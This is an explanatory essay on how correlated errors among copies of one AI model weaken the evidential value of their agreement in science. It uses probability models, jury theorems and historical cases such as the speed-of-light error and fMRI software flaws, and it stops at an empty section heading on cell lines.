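# Correlated Blind Spots When Copies of a Few AI Models Do Most of Science

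## Copies of a model and the value of independent confirmation

A blind spot in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an error that the model reliably fails to notice or a hypothesis that it reliably fails to propose. Two models have correlated blind spots when both miss the same things. This matters for science because a few companies make the leading language models, and a user can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If such copies did most research, a thousand agreeing results could rest on a single error, and an idea that the model never produces might go untested. How serious this is depends first on how much the copies have in common.

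### What two copies share

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers its developer fixed during training. A copy is one running instance of the model, and an operator starts another by loading the same weights again.

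Copies of a model have the same weights, but they can differ in their prompt (the instructions they receive), their context (everything else they have to work from, such as papers, data and the results of earlier steps) and the random draws used to generate their output. One copy may get the role of a sceptical statistician and a folder of clinical trials, while another gets the role of a chemist and no trials, and their reports may look like the work of two people. But both copies share whatever training put into the weights, such as a false claim about a drug, a habit of using one statistical test, or ignorance of some little-read literature.

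The random draws produce sampling noise, the part of a model's error that changes from run to run, and repetition removes it. If a model gets a question wrong in two runs out of ten, the majority answer of a hundred runs will almost certainly be right. Systematic error recurs across runs, so repetition only makes the wrong answer look better supported. If the model gives the same wrong answer in nine runs out of ten, about ninety of a hundred runs will agree on it. Differences in context can add more than the random draws do, because a copy that reads a new measurement has information that the weights do not contain.

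The same point applies inside a single AI system. A research agent is a language model with tools and memory that let it carry out research steps by itself. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes one such agent, Co-Scientist, which directs many subagents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, roughly as a research group would. If all the subagents in such a system run on one model, the subagent that criticises a hypothesis has the same weights as the one that proposed it.

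### Why separate confirmation counts

Scientists trust a result more when separate groups reach it, because separate groups tend to go wrong for different reasons. Suppose two laboratories each have a one-in-ten chance of a false result. If their sources of error are unrelated, both go wrong one time in a hundred. If the errors all come from a faulty reagent that both laboratories bought, both go wrong one time in ten, and the second laboratory's result adds no evidence.

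In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues that science can correct itself because the people who produce results and the people who check them have different equipment, training and incentives. When an AI repeats the work of another AI with the same architecture, Jeannot calls the result an "echo". This contrast overstates the independence of human scientists a little, since they share textbooks and fashions too. Jeannot also counts freedom from the confirmation biases of whole research communities among AI's advantages. Both claims can be true, because a model may lack a field's old prejudice but bring a new one into every laboratory at once.

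People can easily miscount independent sources, even without AI. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. One has examined the firm's audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and another has interviewed its suppliers. If the three had instead written different, detailed arguments from the same credit-rating report, their matching predictions would be much weaker evidence. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the texts alone, because analysts with separate evidence can write near-identical reports, and analysts who share a single source can write reports that look unrelated.

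Bara also separates a shared source from a shared reader, and the shared reader is the more interesting case for copies. Having ten copies read ten separate data sets is a real gain, but they may still misread all ten in the same way. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes a blunt correction to classical methods for combining answers, which assume that the answerers err independently. It scales down the votes of agents on one base model until the group counts as about one vote. That seems right when the copies answer from their weights alone, but probably too harsh when each has seen different data.

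Communication between agents can make it even easier to overcount independent confirmations. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that rapid exchange among agents can amplify an initial mistake. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes one way this could happen, which it calls "replication laundering." An AI system cites another system's claim as prior evidence, and the claim is later treated as a confirmation without any new experiment.

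### Mistakes, leanings and missing hypotheses

Discussions of AI in science often treat three concerns as one, though each needs different evidence. The simplest is that copies of a model make the same mistakes on questions that have a right answer. For example, they might all give the same wrong value for a physical constant or miss the same bug in analysis code. Researchers can test for this fairly directly by giving models questions with known answers and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

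Copies of a model may also tend to make the same choice when several options are defensible. An economist who estimates the effect of a policy has to decide which years to include, what to do with outliers and which variables to control for, and competent people decide differently. When many teams analyse the same data, the spread of their results shows how much the conclusion depends on those decisions. Copies that tend to decide alike would produce a narrow spread, making the conclusion seem less dependent on those decisions than it is, even if each analysis could pass review. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) finds this prediction in several earlier accounts of AI in research and sets out to test it on agents that carry out a whole empirical study, which nobody had done directly.

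Copies of a model can also all miss the same hypothesis. This is harder to notice than a shared mistake, which at least appears in a paper where somebody can find it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents can drift toward safe and familiar ideas when developers tune them for caution.

For now, an AI system can also widen the search. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs to test against liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is weak evidence because it is a single case reported by the company that makes the system. Still, the gain came from adding a different source of ideas, and it would shrink if every group consulted the same one.

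Copies can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, ten copies might choose ten different regression models but all load the data with the same coding error. The remedies also differ. An experiment can expose a shared mistake, and more varied prompts might reduce a shared leaning, but an experiment can't test a hypothesis that nobody has proposed.

### From computer security to science

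The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a field with a single crop is efficient, but a single pest can destroy all of it. Computer scientists made similar comparisons with biology in the 1990s. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) pointed out that manufacturers make many identical machines, so a method for breaking into one works on all the others with the same configuration. They demonstrated a defense by altering a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, to add between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to larger blocks of memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed because it relied on exact distances in memory.

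Random variation helps only where it changes the feature that causes the failure. Forrest and colleagues expected such variation to do little against race conditions, in which two normally working programs conflict over a shared file. The same limit applies to language models, because random sampling varies the path to an answer but doesn't change the weights.

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) used the argument to warn publicly about Microsoft Windows, which by their figures made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. (The trade association that published the report had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings for years.) The report distinguishes redundancy from diversity. Spare machines of the same kind protect against random faults but do little against a weakness they all share. To protect against that, a network needs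 machines of different kinds. Similarly, running more copies of a model reduces sampling noise but does little to reduce their shared systematic error.

The security argument depends on an attacker or some other shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm can do worse even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list.

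Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though both would do better on average if both kept their human evaluators. The first condition is that when two equally good rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. A committee filling two posts should then rank the remaining candidates afresh after its first hire, instead of hiring its original runner-up. The second condition is that a firm gains from having a less accurate rival, because that rival leaves better candidates behind.

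The theorem shows that such an algorithm exists but does not show that the loss is large. If the shared ranking were perfect, the firms would hire the two best people, which is the best possible outcome. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. The hiring model also fits science only loosely, because a candidate can take only one job, while two laboratories can, and sometimes should, test the same hypothesis.

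Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They call it outcome homogenization when the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker, and they measure it as a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every model fails) ÷ (product of the models' separate failure rates)

If three models each fail 10 percent of applicants and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail the same applicant one time in a thousand. If all three actually fail the same ten applicants in a thousand, then H, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate, is 10. Because H adjusts for each model's error rate, it can reveal a shared weakness even among very accurate models.

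Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Shared training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how the model was adapted. Training only a small final layer on top of the shared model consistently led to more uniform outcomes than finetuning, which adjusts the model's own weights. Research agents built on the same foundation model therefore do not necessarily share the same failures, but copies of one model have had no separate adaptation that could make their failures differ.

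In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett applied the farming metaphor to science. They worry that science would narrow without scientists noticing. In what they call a monoculture of knowing, researchers come to favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. Messeri and Crockett see a small precedent in social science, where self-report questionnaires, which are easy to put online, became more common than measurements of behaviour as online studies became popular. In a monoculture of knowers, the standpoint that AI tools get from their developers and training data displaces those of people with different training and life experience.

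Each monoculture comes with its own illusion. Under the "illusion of exploratory breadth", scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. The many new findings hide this narrowing. Under the "illusion of objectivity", scientists believe the tool has no standpoint or represents all standpoints.

Messeri and Crockett support their argument with existing literature but do not measure how AI has changed the range of hypotheses. Their argument also applies beyond copies, because science done with five very different models could still neglect whatever is hard to quantify. They think the danger comes from misplaced trust and from how productive the tools are, so they do not expect better models to remove it. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) later studied the monoculture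 of knowing in simulations, where uniform AI advice helped only under narrow conditions.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from companies that sell the models. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September study from Google and academic partners, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Nearly half of them use some form of AI every day, and they report saving just under seven hours a week on average.

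The surveyed scientists also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift toward safer questions. Models may contribute to this shift by steering people toward familiar ideas, but scarce laboratory time could also explain it, and a survey cannot easily separate the two. However, these scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants, which may offer some protection against shared blind spots, since a protein-structure predictor and a chatbot are unlikely to make the same errors.

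*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists exploring research directions often ask the model what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually bring the idea themselves. So models already have some influence on the choice of what to investigate, where a missing hypothesis would do harm. The scientists follow up on about a third of their requests to have the output clarified, checked or revised.

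Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. Its main finding, as reported in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists turn to AI mainly for tasks it already does well, rather than for what they consider their hardest problems. This is sensible for each scientist, but across a whole field it could add up to the drift that Messeri and Crockett describe.

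These studies measure how scientists use AI, not how much research AI carries out by itself. AI doing most of science is still a projection. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already had good data, and finds that experimental validation remains slow and expensive. Even at Google DeepMind, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva describes a working day spent reviewing what agents ran overnight as still to come, and says agents are not yet fully reliable. Mathematics and computer science are probably closest to working this way, because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for a laboratory experiment.

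## What shared error does to the weight of agreement

We can use simple probability to estimate how much evidence a thousand agreeing copies provide. This depends mostly on the error correlation ρ, which measures how much two sources tend to err together. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always make the same error.

### Averaging many copies

Suppose a chemist asks many copies of a model for the melting point of a new compound and averages their answers. Each answer is the true value plus two errors:

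answer = truth + b + e

Here b is the systematic error, which all the copies share for a given compound, and e is the sampling noise. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. One copy is then typically off by 7.1 degrees. Averaging shrinks only the noise, so the average of ten copies is typically off by 5.2 degrees, and the average of a thousand by 5.0.

The general formula uses the variance, which is the average squared error. If σ² is the variance of one copy's error, systematic error supplies a share ρ of it and sampling noise supplies the rest. Averaging n copies divides only the noise by n:

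variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

For n fully independent sources, the variance would be σ²/n. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number, which is how many independent sources would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the melting-point example, ρ is 0.5, so a thousand copies are worth 1000/500.5, or about two, independent sources. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many copies the chemist runs.

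| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of 10 copies | Effective number of 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The chemist could easily miss the problem, because the usual way to estimate the uncertainty of an average is to divide the scatter of the answers by √n. For a thousand copies with a scatter of 5 degrees, this gives 0.16 degrees, but the average is off by about 5 degrees, roughly thirty times as much.

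A low effective number means that repetition adds little, not that the copies are inaccurate. If ten independent laboratories were each typically off by 30 degrees, their average would be off by about 9.5 degrees, which is a larger error than a single copy's.

### Majority votes

When a question has a yes-or-no answer, a majority vote takes the place of the average. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result on such votes in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. If all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100 percent. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of three and about 98 percent of the time in a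 group of 101.

Independence also makes the margin of a vote very informative. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula. If each adviser is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

Suppose fourteen advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. If they split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5 percent chance of being right. By the same calculation, a unanimous vote would be wrong only about once in 140,000 times.

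Copies of a model don't meet the independence condition, even if they never communicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes that don't influence each other can still go wrong together if they have a common cause, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. If the shared evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. Copies of a model also share weights, which are another common cause.

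*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) shows that a majority still becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added, if the average correlation between voters is small enough. The average can stay small when errors are correlated only within small groups. If 1,000 laboratories form 100 groups of ten, with an error correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, the average over all pairs is only about 0.0045, and the laboratories are worth about 182 independent ones. With copies of one model, every pair is correlated, so adding copies does not lower the average.

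Influence between voters adds to the correlation. In a classic model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose the voters and the leader are each right 60 percent of the time. If voters copy the leader more than one time in six, a mistaken leader is enough to make the majority wrong, and even a huge group is right only as often as the leader is. Research agents that all read one influential report could behave like this.

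Dietrich and Spiekermann's (2012) theorem fits copies of a model more closely than Condorcet's because it allows for questions on which most voters are wrong. It assumes that votes are independent given the circumstances of the question, and that circumstances are at least as likely to help voters as to mislead them by the same amount. Larger groups are then still more accurate than small ones. But even a huge group can be wrong, because its accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which a single voter is more likely right than wrong.

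Copies with the same prompt and context meet the first assumption almost exactly, because only their random draws differ. Suppose a model is right in nine runs out of ten on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and in only one run out of ten on the other 20 percent. One copy is right 74 percent of the time and a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, but adding more copies can never raise this above 80 percent. The user also learns very little from the margin. When fourteen copies agree unanimously, they are right 80 percent of the time, and when they split 8 to 6, the majority is right 79 percent of the time.

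*Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reverse the majority's advantage as well as erode it, making a vote less accurate than a single copy. For example, suppose a model is always right on 40 percent of questions, but on the rest it gives the right answer in only four runs out of ten and the same wrong answer in the other six. One copy is right 64 percent of the time. A majority of a thousand copies is right only about 40 percent of the time, because it almost always chooses the wrong answer on the harder questions.

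The effective number doesn't reveal this danger. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a team of correlated voters by a smaller team of independent ones. This approximation gives about 77 percent for the model that levels off at 80 percent, which is reasonably close, but it gives 68 percent for the model that falls to 40 percent. Large votes depend on how many questions have a wrong answer as the favourite, and the error correlation doesn't measure this.

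In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made mostly the same errors when predicting stocks. Although the three models come from different developers, their error correlation was 0.96, which makes them worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, while three independent voters of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9 percent. Some of this correlation probably comes from the market, since a surprise after the prediction makes every forecaster who expected the opposite wrong at once.

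### Why a third positive can lower belief

So far, extra agreement from correlated sources has mostly added little, but under some conditions it counts against the result. Suppose several copies of a research agent each run a separate experiment on the same hypothesis, which has a 10 percent chance of being true. A sound experiment gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true (its power) and 5 percent of the time if it is false (its false-positive rate). There is also a 3 percent chance that the copies share a flaw, perhaps a bug in their analysis code, that makes all of them report a positive result whether or not the hypothesis is true.

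Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, compares how likely the results are if the hypothesis is true with how likely they are if it is false. The probability of getting k positives out of k experiments is:

- if the hypothesis is true: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.8ᵏ
- if the hypothesis is false: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05ᵏ

The table compares this with a case in which each experiment has its own separate 3 percent chance of a flaw.

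| Positives, with no negatives | Belief in the hypothesis, shared flaw possible | Probability that the shared flaw is present | Belief in the hypothesis, separate flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 20% | 53% |
| 2 | 69% | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 66% | 38% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 56% | 49% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 33% | 74% | over 99.99% |

The second positive is valuable because it nearly rules out bad luck. Two sound experiments would both give false positives only 0.25 percent of the time, so if the hypothesis is false, a shared flaw is almost the only explanation left. A third positive doesn't weaken that explanation, because flawed copies always report positives. But it counts slightly against a real effect, because sound experiments would miss one a fifth of the time. As the run of positives gets longer, a shared flaw becomes the more likely explanation for it, and eventually an almost certain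 one. The results then carry no information, and belief returns to the original 10 percent.

Replacing one of five positives with a negative can raise belief. Belief is 99.9 percent after four positives and one negative, but 56 percent after five positives, because flawed copies always report positives and so could not have produced the negative. If flawed copies instead report positives 95 percent of the time, the effect is weaker, with belief at 88 percent after four positives and one negative and 62 percent after five positives.

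*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out this effect for several cases, including police line-ups. In its line-up model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. But 1 percent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the other people in the line don't match the description, and in those 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

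Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in an ancient rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. The calculation for the Sanhedrin is only rough, because the judges talked to each other and nobody knows their error rates.

Their example from cryptography is closer to copies of a model, because it involves one program running many times. To check that a large number is prime, software repeats a randomised test, and each round lets a non-prime through at most a quarter of the time. Enough rounds should push the risk below 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error can change the program so that it accepts every number. After a month in memory, the chance of this is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Further rounds do not reduce that chance, but error-correcting memory does, because it corrects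 the kind of error that would affect every round.

The 3 percent chance of a shared flaw in the research example is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. Belief peaks at 98 percent after three positives if the chance is 0.1 percent, but never rises above 42 percent if it is 10 percent. If the chance of a shared flaw is f, no amount of agreement can multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis by more than 1/f. Raising belief from 10 percent to 95 percent requires multiplying the odds by 171, which is impossible unless f is below about 0.6 percent.

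The fall in belief also depends on each copy having its own chance of missing a real effect. If the copies all reanalyse one data set, they will tend to find the effect or miss it together, even when they have no flaw. More positives would then do little to raise or lower belief. Gunn and colleagues point out another exception, in which flawed tests are still slightly more likely to be positive when the effect is real. Belief then falls for a while but rises again as the weak evidence accumulates.

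### When varied evidence confirms more

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy says that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, tested it with a model of an instrument that may be unreliable. A reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one is a randomiser, which reports a positive with a fixed probability *a* whatever the truth is.

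Bovens and Hartmann compared two positives from the same instrument with one positive from each of two independent instruments. The independent pair confirms the hypothesis more over most values of the model, but the single instrument does better when

(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2

where r is the initial probability that an instrument is reliable. Suppose that r and a are both 0.2, that the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, and that the hypothesis starts at even odds. Two positives from one instrument raise belief to 88 percent, while two from separate instruments raise it to 84 percent. A randomiser of this kind would report a negative four times out of five, so two positives in a row are good evidence that the instrument works.

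Claveau (2013) objected to treating unreliable sources as randomisers. It is odd to assume that two reports from one broken instrument share the fault but not the direction of the error. In Claveau's model, an unreliable source is systematically biased, so it always reports a positive or always reports a negative. With the same numbers as before, a second positive from the same instrument now adds nothing, and belief stays at 69 percent. Two independent instruments still raise it to 84 percent. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, proves that when sources are biased in this way, two reports from fully independent sources always confirm more than two reports with fully shared reliability.

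A model with a blind spot is more like the biased instrument than the randomiser, which is closer to a model that is guessing. Repeated runs are therefore a reasonable test of whether a model is guessing, since its answers would vary if it were, but they can't show that the model is free of bias.

Another way to vary the evidence is to test a different prediction of the hypothesis, but a positive result can lower belief in the hypothesis if it comes from the same source. Claveau and Grenier give an example in which the source is 75 percent likely to be reliable and the hypothesis is 50 percent likely to be true. Each prediction comes true 33 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 percent of the time if it is false. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79 percent. A second positive report on the same prediction leaves it at 79 percent, but one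 on a different prediction lowers it to 67 percent. Two such rare successes are harder to believe than a source that always reports success, and the probability of that bias rises from 8 percent at the start to 67 percent. A research agent that confirms one unlikely prediction after another might deserve the same suspicion.

A biased source may still respond partly to the truth. Osimani and Landes model this kind of partial bias in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, using commercially sponsored drug studies as an example. In their model, whether to repeat a study in the same set-up or use a different one depends on whether a positive result from a biased study is stronger or weaker evidence than one from an unbiased study. If it is stronger, perhaps because the biased study misses fewer real effects, repetition confirms more. The probability of bias doesn't affect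 which choice is better.

Two models that share some of their training data are only partly independent, and the thesis has further exceptions in such cases. Claveau and Grenier found numerically that a small step toward more independent sources can weaken confirmation even when the sources are probably reliable. When the reports concern fully independent predictions, this happens in at least 12 percent of the combinations of values they examined. A small step toward more varied predictions fails to help in about 28 percent of combinations. Some combinations may be much more common in practice than others, so these percentages are not probabilities. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb but not a general law.

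## When human scientists shared an error

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence the more often they share a flaw, and the calculations above used an assumed figure for how often that happens. The history of human science gives a rough idea of how common shared flaws are, how long they last and what exposes them.

### Physical constants

Physicists publish their measurements with error bars, so later measurements can test whether those error bars were wide enough. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) ran this test on the speed of light and other constants in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986. In *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) describe the measure, called the surprise index, as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. It should be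 about 2 percent if the error bars are accurate, but it was roughly 10 to 40 percent.

The 2 percent benchmark is somewhat strict, because it leaves out the new measurement's own error. If the new measurement is only as precise as the old one, the expected share is about 10 percent. An index of 40 percent is much harder to explain this way, since new measurements are usually more precise than old ones.

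Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, avoided this problem by dividing the difference between two measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty. The study covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The table shows how often the difference exceeded three or five combined standard deviations.

| Type of measurement | More than 3 | More than 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected if errors follow a bell curve | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
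| Medical trials | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% |

In the laboratory comparisons, many laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. These blind measurements disagree the most, possibly because scientists elsewhere adjust their work until it matches what they expect. Differences in the laboratories' skill and in the kind of measurement could also contribute.

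Error bars are often too narrow because of how scientists estimate them. Youden (1961) explained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that a laboratory often bases its estimate on a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series misses any error that stays constant throughout, just as the scatter among copies of a model misses any error the copies share. Similarly, Bailey's method detects errors that differ between laboratories but misses an error they all make, because their results still agree.

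Bailey describes an error that nobody had thought to look for. During the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, electric trains affected measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle. Current leaked from the railway lines, flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed the magnetic field. Repeating the measurement on the same collider would not have revealed the cause. Physicists found it after better monitoring showed unexpected changes in the field.

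The speed of light is a clearer case of many scientists agreeing on a wrong value. In the late 1920s the physicist Raymond Birge began compiling recommended values for physical constants, because physicists were using inconsistent ones. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, list the three measurements of the speed of light that Birge had in 1929. Albert Michelson's was 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, which fits today's value of 299,792. An older measurement, after Birge's corrections, was 299,790, give or take 10, and the third was much too low.

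Physicists then moved away from the right answer. Isaac reports in *Escape from Zanzibar* that Michelson's collaborators published a new value of 299,774 km/s in 1935, based on almost 3,000 observations. Measurements in 1937, 1940 and 1941 used a different technique and gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4, about 17 too low.

The error lasted until the late 1940s. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar found that the official value produced systematic errors in position, and that a higher value removed most of them. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy while using an American radar system for surveying. After checking the equipment and calculations for other faults, Aslakson used known distances on the ground to calculate a value of 299,792.4. More precise laboratory measurements soon agreed, and by 1953 a major review of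 the constants had dropped all values older than Aslakson's.

In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their error bars implied. Such close agreement was a warning sign, like the unanimous witnesses in the line-up example. Birge's explanation was that an experimenter keeps looking for sources of error until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops. The investigators were therefore all working toward the same value, even though their instruments differed.

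This explanation is plausible, but it was made in hindsight. Birge may also have made the mistake look more surprising than it was. He left out the more scattered observations, which gave the 1935 result a stated uncertainty of 6. Including them would have raised the uncertainty to 13.3, and today's value would be less than one and a half standard deviations from the 1935 result.

A better-known story concerns the charge of the electron, which Robert Millikan measured by watching charged drops of oil. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later measurements rose gradually from Millikan's value because experimenters looked harder for mistakes when their results were far above it. Henrion and Fischhoff confirm part of the background, reporting that Millikan's 1912 value was off by 0.6 percent, or three standard deviations, because of a faulty figure for the viscosity of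 air. The error was discovered 15 years later.

That does not confirm the gradual creep, which is best treated as an anecdote. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity figure would have made a similar error, even with no wish to agree with Millikan. Isaac still counts the episode as a case of scientists following an accepted value, and says more precise X-ray measurements ended it.

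Sometimes nobody finds the source of a shared error. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six pre-1973 measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained the difference.

### Brain-imaging software

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. With so many voxels to test, some will look active by chance, so the software applies a correction that should limit the risk of any false positive in the whole brain to 5 percent. One common method selects the voxels that pass an initial threshold, then checks whether they form clusters too large to be noise.

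In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested this on data where any positive result had to be false. They took scans of 396 healthy people at rest, analyzed them as if the people had been doing a task, and drew random groups from them. They ran almost 2 million analyses with the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. The cluster method gave false positives in up to 60 percent of analyses with a lenient initial threshold of 0.01, but it worked much better with a threshold of 0.001.

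The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the test to 3 million analyses and traced the fault mainly to an assumption about noise. The software's test for whether a cluster is too large to be chance depends on how similar the noise is in nearby voxels. The packages modeled this similarity as fading with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so noise alone produces larger clusters than the model predicts.

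Press coverage focused on a different fault, a 15-year-old bug in AFNI. But Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson agreed in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017) that the bug mattered little. In one example, fixing it lowered the false-positive rate only from 31.0 to 27.1 percent. Slides from AFNI (2017) call the assumption about noise a "much bigger flaw", which AFNI had shared with FSL and SPM for "unnumbered years". Using a second package would have exposed the bug but not the bigger flaw, because different programmers had built the same assumption into each package.

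Default settings also influenced who made the error. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a NISOx blog post by the paper's co-author Thomas Nichols, includes a breakdown of 480 published studies. About 65 percent of the FSL studies used FSL's default threshold, a lenient 0.01, and about 69 percent of the SPM studies used SPM's default of 0.001. Most researchers may have just kept the default setting.

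Incentives probably contributed too. A commentary from Stanford describes a growing number of papers that did most of their analysis in FSL or SPM but switched to AFNI's tool for the correction. That tool corrected too little, so it produced more positive results. Researchers who never spoke to each other could all have started to prefer it for that reason.

The original paper overstated the damage by implying that the fault affected all 40,000 fMRI studies. Nichols regretted the number, and the journal agreed to print a correction after first refusing. Nichols estimated that about 15,000 papers had used the cluster method and corrected for testing so many voxels, about 3,500 of them with the lenient threshold. He estimated that another 13,000 had made no such correction. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) lowered the estimate of 3,500 to about 2,500, out of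 23,000 papers. Even those papers may be right, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis.

Critics had argued that the pretend tasks were unrealistic and caused the false positives. The 2018 study tested two new designs and got essentially the same result. It also examined a weakness in the permutation test, the researchers' preferred alternative, which estimates chance results by reshuffling the data. The test worked well for comparing two groups, but sometimes gave too many false positives when used to look for activity in a single group. One cause was a signal from a large vein, which appeared in the same place in many people.

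Eklund and colleagues could make the discovery because other groups had already shared their scans publicly. Researchers had rarely tested the software on real scans, which are expensive to collect, and had mostly used simulated data. A simulation with bell-curve noise would not have revealed the problem. The team found the bug in AFNI because its code was open.

### Misidentified cell lines

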